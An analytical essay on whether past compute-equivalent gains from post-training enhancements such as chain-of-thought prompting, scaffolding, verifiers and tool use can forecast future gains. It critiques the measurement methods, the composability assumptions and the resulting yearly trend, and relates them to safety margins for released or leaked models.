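# Can past gains from post-training forecast future ones when methods and domains change?

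## What is being forecast, and what the forecast assumes

Post-training enhancements are techniques that make an AI model more capable after its main training run has ended, at a small fraction of the cost of that run. Examples include teaching a model to use a web browser and asking it to write out its reasoning before it answers. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure these improvements in a common unit, the amount of extra training computation ("compute") that would have produced the same improvement, and to extend the total into the future as a trend. If the trend holds, it gives an estimate of what a model that exists today will be able to do in two or three years, when people have found better ways of using it. But those better ways do not exist yet, and people may apply them to tasks and models that the data behind the trend do not cover.

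### Base models and enhancements

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in stages. Pre-training comes first and costs the most. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which process billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. The result is a base model. Forecasters use the term slightly more broadly, for any model used as the starting point for an enhancement.

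Developers then refine the base model in post-training. Much of this is fine-tuning, further training on a far smaller set of examples chosen to bring out particular skills. Developers check whether a change has helped by comparing scores on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. Until recently, most of the rise in scores came from larger pre-training runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used, so a forecast that ignores enhancements misses more now than it would have a few years ago.

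*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys the enhancements known at the end of 2023 and sorts them into five types.

- Tools. The developers of WebGPT gave the language model GPT-3 a web browser, collected about 6,200 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions, and fine-tuned the model on them.
- Prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user puts a few worked examples into the request, with the reasoning written out, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. Nobody retrains anything, though the longer answers can take ten times as much compute.
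- Scaffolding, a program around the model that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes and act in several steps. AutoGPT, which became popular in April 2023, has the model GPT-4 break a goal into sub-tasks, rank them, store them and carry them out in a loop.
- Choosing among solutions. The model writes 100 answers to a mathematics problem, and a copy of it, fine-tuned to judge whether a solution is correct, picks the most promising. A cheaper version submits whichever answer turns up most often.
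- Better fine-tuning data. Ordinary text-cleaning software strips out much of the notation in scientific papers. The developers of Minerva kept the notation in, and fine-tuned an existing model on 118 gigabytes of papers cleaned in this way.

The fine-tuning in these examples typically costs less than 1% of pre-training, although Minerva's cost about 10%. The line between an enhancement and a new model is partly a matter of choice. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, three researchers working with SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, proposed a boundary in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They count a technique as an enhancement if its one-time cost is at most 10% of the original training cost and it makes the model at most 100 times as expensive to run. They call these numbers very arbitrary. Their data still include a technique outside this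 boundary, picking the best of 100 solutions with a fine-tuned judge, which costs about 200 times as much as a single answer.

### Gains in units of compute

Ten points more on a mathematics test and ten points more on a general-knowledge quiz are different achievements, and some benchmarks do not use percentages at all. Davidson and colleagues got around this by asking how much more pre-training would have produced the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. To find it, one measures how well a model trained with compute C performs without the enhancement, and then how well it performs with it. Next comes an estimate of C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach the higher score. Then

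CEG = C′ / C

In their toy case, an enhanced model matches an unenhanced one trained with five times the compute. Suppose, using invented scores, that a model gets 40% on a benchmark without the enhancement and 55% with it. A larger version of the model that reaches 55% without the enhancement took five times as much compute to train, so C′ = 5C and the CEG is 5. An enhancement that made no difference would have a CEG of 1.

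The definition requires both C and C′ to be the least compute that reaches the score, so developers must have balanced model size against the amount of data as well as they could. It also requires the extra compute to go into more of the same general pre-training rather than practice on tasks like those in the benchmark. Few published experiments fit the definition exactly, so most CEG figures are estimates or lower bounds.

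A CEG measures the gain from a particular enhancement on a particular benchmark. A CEG of 5 therefore doesn't mean the enhanced model is as good all round as one trained with five times the compute. More pre-training tends to help with nearly everything, whereas learning to use a calculator improves a model's arithmetic and not much else.

To measure progress over time, Lifland and colleagues define total CEG as the gain, relative to one base model, from the best workable combination of all enhancements available at a given date. The combination need not include every enhancement, since some do the same job and using too many would exceed the cost limits. They express the total in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a CEG of 10 is one order of magnitude, a CEG of 100 is two, and the toy case is about 0.7. A steady trend of r orders of magnitude a year would multiply the total CEG by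 10^(r × t) over t years. With r = 1, roughly their tentative estimate, a model released today would perform two years from now as though it had received 100 times its actual training compute.

### Three kinds of progress

That last figure is about one model, and it is easy to mistake it for something else. Lifland and colleagues picture progress as a grid, with models of successive years along one side and enhancements of successive years along the other. Every cell is a pairing of a model with a set of enhancements, and three routes through the grid correspond to three different quantities. With 2024 and 2026 as example dates, they look like this:

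| Quantity | Starting point | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to one fixed model | 2024 model, 2024 enhancements | 2024 model, 2026 enhancements |
| Progress of the newest models | 2024 model, 2024 enhancements | 2026 model, 2026 enhancements |
| Progress with enhancements held fixed | 2024 model, 2024 enhancements | 2026 model, 2024 enhancements |

Charts of record benchmark scores show the combined effect of better pre-training and better enhancements in the newest models, so anyone who uses them to judge what a two-year-old model can now do will probably overestimate it. Progress with enhancements held fixed leaves out the gains being forecast here, but it can be used to measure them. The CEG does this by estimating how much scaling would match the gain from an enhancement to one fixed model. Scaling here means extra compute alone, so it is narrower than the last row of the table, which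 also includes improvements in training algorithms.

Separating these quantities takes care. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tried to measure how much successive rounds of post-training had added to GPT-4. It ran the pre-trained version, the first public release and the June 2023 update with the same simple scaffolding, then tried more elaborate scaffolding on the June version. It left out the later GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably had a different base, which could have explained any difference in score. METR also ran its most elaborate scaffolding on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. That comparison comes close to measuring progress with enhancements held fixed, though OpenAI had done its own post-training on each model.

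### Who needs the gain to one fixed model

The progress of the newest models can help forecast what the best AI systems will do in 2028. The gain to one fixed model matters for decisions about a model that already exists, especially whether to publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall such open-weight models, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. Anyone with a copy can also add enhancements that appear later. Theft or a leak has the same effect. Lifland and colleagues had this case in mind when they sought an input for SaferAI's quantitative risk assessments. They argued that any assessment of an open, stolen or leaked model should allow for later enhancements.

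The low cost of some enhancements adds to the concern. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which few organisations could afford. They also found enhancements whose fine-tuning took less than 0.01% of the pre-training compute, which would cost under $5,000 for a model of that price. Far more people can therefore improve a model than can build one, and they may not share the developer's aims.

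A developer that keeps its weights private is in a better position because it can watch what customers do with the model and cut off dangerous uses. But its own staff keep improving the model between rounds of safety tests. METR lists this, alongside outside actors, as a reason to leave a safety margin between the ability that testers measure and the level they regard as dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which grades the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, likewise gives improved scaffolding as an example of a change outside the model that can call for new protective measures even if the model stays the same. Such policies now have some legal weight in California and under the European Union's AI Act. To calculate its safety margin, a company needs an estimate of future gains.

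### The doubt about the trend

Most of the weaknesses that Lifland and colleagues list in their own estimate concern measurement: thin data, guesses about how post-training enhancements (PTEs) combine, and an "average task" that nobody has defined properly. But they also write that even a cleanly estimated historical trend may be of little use for predicting future gains, because "Current PTEs or domains might not be representative of future PTEs or domains." Better data on the enhancements of 2020 to 2023 would not remove this worry, since it would not show whether the next technique will resemble the earlier ones.

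Social scientists call this a problem of external validity, the extent to which a result from one setting holds in another. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes the standard definition, by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, which is whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) adds mechanisms and time. Most of these have a counterpart in AI. The treatment is the enhancement, the outcome is performance on some task, and models take the place of persons. *External Validity* also distinguishes between generalising from a sample to the population it came from and applying a result to a different population, which is usually even harder. A forecast about techniques that nobody has invented looks much more like the second case, since no sample of past papers could have included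 them.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, have written the idea down for AI experiments. Let ψ be a training recipe, meaning everything the developers control in producing a model, let a be some change to it, and let y be the outcome. The effect of the change is the expected outcome with it minus the expected outcome without it:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

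The recipe appears in the formula because the effect may depend on it. External validity then concerns the difference between τ for the recipe tested and τ for the recipe of interest. That difference is sometimes small. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They also cite several studies in which such predictions held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. They stress that researchers cannot tell which case applies from small experiments alone and have to run the larger experiment.

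Findley and colleagues note that researchers can never verify an inference about the future at the time of the study. The social scientist Kevin Munger argues more generally that applying a result to a new setting requires knowledge of that setting, which we don't have when the setting is in the future. Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, think this argument proves too much, because every causal inference rests on assumptions, even one from a randomised experiment, and part of a scientist's work is to find assumptions that people can accept. They add that many changes over time have causes that can be studied. One of their examples is that AI companies have a strong incentive to adapt their models to well-known benchmarks, which gradually changes what a score means, and researchers have begun to measure how far this has gone.

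### The forecast as an argument

Given that reply, one way to handle the enhancement trend is to write out what it assumes. A forecaster needs five premises to get from a set of published experiments to a claim about what a particular model will be able to do in a later year.

1. The measurements of past gains are sound. When a paper's results imply that an enhancement was worth a factor of 5 or 20 in training compute, that is about what it was worth.
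2. The separate gains combine into a rate. Most papers test one enhancement at a time, so the forecaster has to know how much of each gain survives when people use several together, and has to be able to date the result well enough to draw a line through it.
3. New methods will arrive at a similar pace and bring gains of similar size. This covers techniques that differ in kind from anything in the data.
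4. The gains carry over from the benchmarks to the tasks that matter. For a risk assessment these may be writing malicious software or planning laboratory work, on which the original papers seldom report a score.
5. The gains hold for the model and the amount of compute in question. The experiments behind the trend used many models of different sizes, and the forecast is about one, which may be much larger than any of them and may have had a good deal of enhancement already.

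The first two premises are about the historical record, and more careful experiments could in principle establish them. The other three are open to the doubt that Lifland, Becker and Campos raised about methods and domains, extended here to models.

Each premise, if false, would affect the forecast differently. If gains did not carry over to other tasks, the forecast could still be right about benchmarks. If gains depended heavily on the model, it might be right on average but badly wrong about a particular model, such as one whose weights have just been published. A change in the pace of invention would make the forecast unreliable for every task and model from then on. The following sections test the premises in turn, beginning with the measurements.

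## How the gain from one method is measured in training compute

Most of the figures behind the trend come from Davidson and colleagues, who ran no experiments of their own. For each enhancement, they searched a single paper's results for a comparison they could convert into training compute. Most of their 13 estimates equate the enhancement to more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning took little compute compared with gains of that size, but answering a question sometimes took about 100 times as much compute as before.

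The compute figures are rough too. LATS is a scaffolding program in which a model explores many approaches to a problem and reflects on its failures. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it uses 80 times the compute of a single answer, but the LATS developers told Lifland and colleagues that they thought the figure was about 168.

### A smaller model that beats a larger one

The more cautious of the two ways to estimate a gain is to find a small model with the enhancement that outscores a larger one without it. The figure for chain-of-thought prompting came from this method. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Google's PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). With ordinary prompts, the 62-billion-parameter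 model solved 9.6% of the problems and the 540-billion-parameter model solved 17.9%. With worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, the 62-billion-parameter model solved 29.9%.

Google trained both models on 780 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so here the ratio of compute is just the ratio of sizes:

CEG ≥ C(large) / C(small) ≈ 540 / 62 ≈ 9

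This is a lower bound because the smaller model finished 12 points ahead, and nobody knows how much more compute PaLM would have needed to close that gap. The gain is probably below 200. A straight line through the two ordinary scores, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives about 200, but the 8-billion-parameter model scored 4.9%, so the curve bends upward. The method is also coarse, because with three model sizes to compare, it can only return bounds of about 8, 9 and 67 for PaLM.

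Where a benchmark offered several usable pairs of models, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair with the highest gain. This works if every pair gives a true lower bound on the same fixed number, because the highest bound is then the closest. It works less well if the scores are noisy or the gain depends on model size, because the rule then favours whichever comparison happened to give a high result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) allows for dependence on model size by defining the CEG as a function of compute.

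### A line through the scores

Often no small model with the enhancement beats a larger one without it. The alternative is to work out how many points extra compute buys and convert the enhancement's points at that rate. If a score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the enhancement adds ΔP points, then

CEG = 10^(ΔP / b)

Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to an experiment from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023). The experiment used a verifier, a model fine-tuned to pick the best of many solutions, on problems from MATH, a set of middle- and high-school mathematics problems. The older method trains the verifier on whether each solution reached the right answer. Lightman and colleagues instead trained it on whether each step was correct. For verifiers built on small models, this change added about 8 points to a score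 of 52%. A verifier built on GPT-4, which had about 200 times as much pre-training compute, scored 72% with the older method. Since 200 times the compute added 20 points and the new method added 8, the new method's gain was equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

Any two points lie on a straight line, so these data cannot test whether the relationship is linear. The two points also differ in how the verifiers' training data were labelled, as well as in compute. Because human labels were expensive, Lightman and colleagues used their large step-trained verifier to label the data for the small ones, including the 52% baseline. The GPT-4 verifier at the other end learned from automatic checks of final answers, which worked noticeably worse than the large verifier's labels in the small-scale tests. With the better labels it would probably have scored above 72%,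 making the line steeper and the gain a little below 8. The CEG also leaves out the labour of the people who marked 800,000 individual steps to train the large verifier.

### A gain of 1,200,000

The straight-line fit failed completely for Minerva. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made Minerva by fine-tuning the PaLM models, then added majority voting, which submits the most common of many answers. Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines to the PaLM scores on four benchmarks and used them to estimate the combined gain from fine-tuning and majority voting.

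| Benchmark | PaLM 8B | PaLM 540B | Minerva 8B with voting | Implied CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5% | 8.8% | 25.4% | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 1.5% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2,400 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science) | 22.0% | 58.7% | 43.4% | 12 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 56.5% | 28.4% | 6 |

On MATH and GSM8K, the enhancements raised the small model's score by almost the same amount, about 24 points, but the implied gains in training compute differ by a factor of 200,000. This is because PaLM improved much less with size on MATH, where 67 times the compute added 7 points, than on GSM8K, where it added 52. At roughly 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a 24-point gain on MATH would take six tenfold increases, or about a million times the compute.

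Taken literally, the figure means that an ordinary PaLM model would have needed more than 2,000 times the compute that Davidson and colleagues assume for GPT-4 to solve a quarter of the problems in MATH. They call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight line is the cause. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which later uses the same unit, treats the training run behind a very large CEG as purely hypothetical, because there isn't enough text to train on.

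The measured gain also depends on which other enhancements the baseline already has. In the GSM8K row, the PaLM scores already include chain-of-thought prompting, which is why they climb so steeply. Without it, PaLM goes only from 4.9% to 17.9%, and a line through those scores would put Minerva's gain at around 2,000 instead of 6.

Minerva's fine-tuning compute, as a share of pre-training, also depends on the model's size. The usual figure of 10% is for the largest model. The 8-billion-parameter model, which produced the large gains, was fine-tuned on 164 billion tokens, about a fifth as many as it was pre-trained on.

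As the philosopher Toby Ord notes, a trend in scores cannot stay straight forever because scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) is probably more accurate near either limit. Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* shows the lower bend on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 operations struggled to do better than guessing, but above that level, scores rose by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A line fitted only to the weaker models would have shown almost no benefit from compute, so nearly any enhancement would have seemed enormous when measured in compute. Lifland and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and Epoch AI did the same for its reasoning models. But fitting a sigmoid requires some scores from the steep part of the curve. PaLM's three scores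 on MATH were all below 9%, and no choice of curve could have made up for the missing higher scores.

Flat stretches like this are probably over-represented in the data, because researchers have good reason to invent techniques for problems that larger models are not solving. On those problems, matching a modest improvement through scale alone would take a huge multiple of the compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that chain of thought helps most on hard, multi-step tasks, with a large model, where "the scaling curve is relatively flat".

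### How far undertraining inflated the gain from chain of thought

The PaLM models were far from the balance between model size and data that the CEG definition assumes. All sizes were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, which is about 90 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 1.4 for the largest. With the same compute, a smaller model trained on more text would have done better than the 540-billion-parameter model. The larger model's score therefore understates what nine times the compute can achieve, which made the estimated gain too high. The estimate can also be too low if the small model was trained on more text than is efficient and the large one is well balanced.

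Davidson and colleagues therefore re-estimated the gain from chain of thought, using scores from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They expected that paper's models to be less undertrained, though they lacked details of the training. They fitted a line between the scores of the 52-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter models on each of eight benchmarks and used it to estimate the gain for the smaller model. The gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the benchmarks.

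On the eighth benchmark, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, the gain measured in training compute was 0.05, even though chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. The larger model had scored lower than the smaller one, so the line through their scores sloped downward, and a higher score corresponded to a smaller model.

The drop from 9 to about 1.5 can't be taken as the size of the undertraining bias, because too much else changed between the two estimates. The first came from mathematics problems with free-form answers, and the second mostly from multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and common sense. The later models were also dialogue assistants, already fine-tuned on human feedback. Finally, the first estimate was a bound taken from the most favourable pair, while the second was a fitted value.

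The choice of tasks could by itself explain much of the drop. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which combines results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, finds large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic. Even on PaLM the gains were uneven. At 62 billion parameters, chain of thought lowered the score on AQuA from 25.6% to 22.4%, and on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, from 48.2% to 46.7%. On another set, ASDiv, it added 3 points, while moving to the 540-billion-parameter model added 13, so chain of thought was equivalent to multiplying training compute by less than 2. Gains can therefore be small even in an undertrained model family, and undertraining may account for only a minor part of the difference. Lifland and colleagues thought it debatable which figure was more relevant to their forecast and used 3.

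### Baselines and the choice of benchmark

Two of the 13 estimates compare models from different families, which may differ in architecture and training data as well as compute. One is for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on explanations written by larger models. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT, whose training compute OpenAI had not published. Davidson and colleagues guessed that ChatGPT had used between 4 and 24 times as much compute as Orca and settled on 10. Comparing across families can understate the gain, or overstate it if the larger model comes from a less efficient family. Orca's estimate is also biased downward, because ChatGPT had itself been through post-training.

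Even within one family, the baseline can be uncertain. Lifland and colleagues found four papers that reported GPT-4's score on HumanEval without scaffolding as 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from LATS above 10 because GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 on this benchmark. Its score was 86.9%, which is higher than three of the four GPT-4 scores but just below the 87%, so the bound depends on which GPT-4 score one accepts.

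The inventors of a method usually choose both the baseline and the benchmark, and they have reasons to choose ones that make the method look good. In one technique, a model writes coding puzzles, solves them and learns from the solutions that run correctly. Davidson and colleagues estimated that its gain was equivalent to more than 22 times the training compute, compared with a model that had no fine-tuning on code. In a separate experiment, the full technique raised a model's score from 7.5% to 38.2%, but fine-tuning on unchecked solutions alone raised it to 21.5%, which is nearly half the improvement.

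InstructGPT, an early system that OpenAI trained on human ratings of its answers, had a gain above 3,900 when measured by how often people preferred its answers, which is what the training optimised. It gained little or nothing on many standard language benchmarks.

A second selection effect arises because calculating a CEG requires a test of the method against larger models without it. Researchers are more likely to run and report that test when they expect the method to do better. Methods that would have done worse than simple scaling may therefore have no CEG, which biases the collection upward even if every published score is accurate.

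Davidson and colleagues called for a controlled experiment on one family of models, with benchmarks chosen in advance. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) came close in *Scale or Reason?*. They had a large model answer the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then fine-tuned models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other and compared them on 18 benchmarks. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning answers scored 55%, slightly above a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the plain answers. Training on reasoning therefore helped about as much as making the model nearly five times larger, with the teacher, prompts and model family held fixed. On general multiple-choice questions, though, it lowered the smallest model's score from 49.6% to 43.5%.

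Boizard and colleagues also counted the compute used for fine-tuning, which the CEG excludes. Reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times as long as plain ones, so training on them took more compute. With equal fine-tuning compute, training a larger model on plain answers gave better results than training a smaller one on reasoning answers at every size they tested, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. This weakens the case for the enhancement for a developer deciding how to use a fixed amount of compute. It matters less to someone who already has the 3-billion-parameter model and wants to know how good it can get, which is what the CEG trend is meant to show.

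### Tasks a bare model cannot attempt

Some enhancements let a model do things it could not do before. A language model without tools can't run a chemistry experiment or collect items in Minecraft, however large it is. GPT-4 has done both with suitable scaffolding. No amount of extra pre-training would match these enhancements, so C′ does not exist and the CEG is undefined.

Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many of the agent programs they described. They suggested comparing one agent program with another, and tried this with LATS on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent program. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without scaffolding added 15 points and, by their estimate, took ten times the training compute. They therefore put the gain from LATS at 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the training compute. This figure again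 comes from a line through two data points, and they called it very uncertain.

These gaps make the overall gains look smaller than they are. The figures omit the enhancements that most widen what a model can do, or capture them only through side benefits such as a better score on a coding test. These enhancements may matter most for a risk assessment.

### When averaging helps

Davidson and colleagues accept that individual estimates can be badly off, but argue that many uncertain estimates can still be informative together. They add that experiments could identify the most misleading ones so that researchers could correct or drop them. They think the figures as a group indicate that cheap enhancements can improve performance as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in pre-training compute.

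Whether this works depends on the kind of error. Suppose each estimate combines the true gain with a bias b that all the estimates share and an error e of its own:

log₁₀(estimate) = log₁₀(true gain) + b + e

Averaging n estimates shrinks their separate errors by a factor of about √n if those errors are independent, but it leaves the shared error b unchanged. If each of 13 estimates is typically off by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3), their average will be off by only about 0.14 orders of magnitude (a factor of 1.4). But if easy baselines have inflated every estimate by a factor of 3, the average will also be three times too high, however many papers of the same sort are added.

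Errors from guessing ChatGPT's compute and from stray measurements of GPT-4 are independent. Errors from choosing favourable benchmarks are shared, because every inventor has the same incentive to choose them. Errors from undertraining are also largely shared, because the estimates for WebGPT, InstructGPT, prompting with solved examples and verification all rely on GPT-3 models, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens regardless of size, and those for chain of thought and Minerva rely on PaLM. Some biases lower the estimates, since many of the figures are lower bounds and the agents are mostly missing, but there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel the rest.

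The average gain also depends on the kind of average used. The arithmetic mean of Minerva's four gains is about 300,000 and the geometric mean is about 700, while on two of the four benchmarks the gain was 12 or less. Statements such as "most gains exceed 5" are safer because a single absurd value has little effect on them. The controlled experiment gives some support for gains of about that size on tasks that suit the enhancement, but none for the figures in the hundreds or thousands.

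A moderate bias shared by all the estimates matters more for a trend than for a typical gain, because forecasters multiply gains together to get a trend, and this multiplies the bias too. If three new enhancements appear in a year, each gain is overestimated by a factor of 2, and the gains combine fully, the estimated trend is too high by a factor of 8, or 0.9 orders of magnitude, a year. That error is nearly as large as the tentative estimate of the whole trend, which is about 1 order of magnitude a year.

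## How separate gains were combined into a yearly trend

The second premise is that separate gains combine into a yearly rate. Lifland and colleagues made the only direct attempt to work out that rate, in a write-up they posted on 8 March 2024 as background for experiments they were planning. The newest enhancements it covers date from October 2023.

### From single gains to a total

Lifland and colleagues took most of their gains, and the five categories, from Davidson and colleagues. They added some newer methods and dated each one by its release. They gave each method a single gain, usually lowered to fit a loosely defined "average task". For example, they gave LATS a gain of 20, although one benchmark implied 400.

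They then gave most methods a composability exponent c between 0 and 1. When a new method joins a category, its gain meets the total already there, and the smaller of the two numbers is discounted:

new total = larger × smaller^c

Two gains were combined by multiplying the larger by the smaller raised to a power c. With c = 1 the gains multiply in full, and with c = 0 the smaller one adds nothing. Prompting with solved examples (May 2020) had a gain of 26, and chain of thought (January 2022) had a gain of 3. The two were thought to combine only moderately well, so c was set to 0.5, giving a prompting total of 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45. The total for tools was 8 × 2^0.2 × 7^0.3, or about 16, with lower exponents because the later tools did much the same job as WebGPT's browser. The exponents are guesses, based mostly on how similar two methods looked.

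A second formula combines the categories, sorted from the largest total, C0, to the smallest, C4:

total CEG = C0 × C1^M × C2^(M²) × C3^(M³) × C4^(M⁴)

The constant M sets how much the lower-ranked categories count. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 because they wanted the result to be at least as high as the best category, with diminishing returns from the rest. The calculation for October 2023 follows.

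| Category | Total | Exponent | Factor contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Choosing among solutions | 161 | 0.6 | 21.1 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 45,000. The result would be about 860 million if the gains from every category multiplied in full, and 169 if only the best category counted.

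The total of 45,000 is hard to believe. In the same write-up, Lifland and colleagues put the training compute of Llama-7B, a small open-weight model, at about 4 × 10^22 operations and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25. Taken literally, their total implies that Llama-7B with every enhancement of 2023 would match an unenhanced model trained with about 90 times GPT-4's compute. The yearly trend depends only on how fast the total grew, not on its level, but that growth was calculated from the same numbers.

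At least one of those numbers looks like an error. The running total for fine-tuning data jumps from 30 to 134 in July 2022, when the only new method has a composability of 0. That method should have added nothing, and nothing else in the table explains the jump. Without the jump, the category would have ended at about 38 instead of 169, and the overall total at about 19,000.

### The slope and its range

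Applying the formula to the running totals at earlier dates gives a rough picture of the curve behind the trend.

| Date | Total CEG with M = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | 26 |
| October 2021 | 160 |
| March 2022 | 2,000 |
| July 2022 | 8,000 |
| March 2023 | 11,000 |
| October 2023 | 45,000 |

From the first date to the last, the total grows by 3.2 orders of magnitude in 3.4 years. Lifland and colleagues fitted a line with a slope of one order of magnitude a year. But the total doesn't change for the first 17 months, and then more than half of the growth (in orders of magnitude) comes in the nine months to July 2022, partly because of the unexplained jump. Average growth to the last date is about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year if measured from October 2021, and 0.6 if measured from July 2022.

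M also affects the slope. Lifland and colleagues recalculated the slope for four values of M that they considered defensible. The last column shows each slope extended for three years.

| M | Slope (orders of magnitude a year) | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 63 times |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 250 times |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 63,000 times |

So a three-year forecast runs from about 63 to about 63,000 times the training compute. If the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was a factor of ten, the low end is a little under two such steps and the high end is nearly five. A safety margin that was ample for the low end would be far too small for the high end. This range comes from a single constant that nobody had measured. Every row uses the same methods, gains, dates and tasks, so any doubt about new methods or domains adds to the uncertainty.

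Errors in the gains also change the slope of the trend line. In May 2020 there was one category, with an exponent of 1. By October 2023 there were five, with exponents that add up to 2.3. If every category total were too high by a factor of 2, the first point would be too high by a factor of 2 and the last by a factor of 2^2.3, or about 5. That would add about 0.1 to the yearly slope, much less than if the gains multiplied in full. The discounting therefore partly protects the slope from a shared bias, provided that M is about right.

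### The example that favoured multiplying

Lifland and colleagues had several reasons to set M low. Using many methods at once may cost too much, few papers report results for combinations, and researchers tend to publish a method's gain on tasks that suit it. They listed one reason to set it higher, an experiment with LATS and ReAct, an earlier technique in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up. On HotpotQA, they put the gain from ReAct alone at 4 and the gain from LATS alone at about 400. Multiplying these gives 1,600, and they calculated about 1,850 for the two together. This surprised them because they had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant. They noted that it was only one data point, but thought the first data point was the most informative.

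The original experiment, in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), doesn't support that reading. It used 100 questions. At their rate of 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the gap between 1,600 and 1,850 corresponds to about one point, or one question.

A worse problem is that "LATS alone" already included ReAct, which was the basic prompt in the run that scored 61%. The run that scored 71% added chain of thought: the model first tried to answer from its own knowledge and looked things up if that failed. The comparison therefore tested the effect of adding chain of thought to LATS with ReAct, not the effect of adding ReAct to LATS.

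The gains also came from two experiments with different baselines. The figure for ReAct relies on *FireAct* (2023), in which GPT-3.5 scored 22.4% with a plain prompt on 500 questions. Lifland and colleagues subtracted roughly that score from the LATS results too. But on the 100 questions the LATS developers used, the plain prompt and ReAct both scored 32%, so ReAct produced no gain. Measured from 32%, the best run gained 39 points, equivalent to about 400 times the compute instead of 1,850 times.

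The same experiments contain some evidence of overlap. Reflexion, which has a model write notes on its failed attempts and try again, scored 51%, 19 points more than ReAct. LATS includes a similar reflection step, and removing it lowered the score from 61% to 56%. Reflection therefore added 19 points without LATS's search and 5 points with it. If points convert to compute at a fixed rate, the composability exponent is the second gain divided by the first, or about 0.26. The LATS developers also suspected that search and reflection helped with the same kinds of question. Without the ReAct example, all the reasons that Lifland and colleagues listed for adjusting M are reasons to lower it.

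### Experiments on combinations

The cleanest way to measure composability is a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of a set of methods on the same model and tasks. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) did this with three tools for translating 400 graduate-level theorems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The model, GPT-5.2, could get a draft from a smaller specialised model, look up the definitions of symbols, or compile its translation in Lean and read the error messages.

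| Tools available | Faithful translations | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | |
| Draft | 24.5% | 4.75 |
| Lookup | 33% | 13.25 |
| Compiler | 61.25% | 41.5 |
| Draft and lookup | 36% | 16.25 |
| Draft and compiler | 58.75% | 39 |
| Lookup and compiler | 62% | 42.25 |
| All three | 60.5% | 40.75 |

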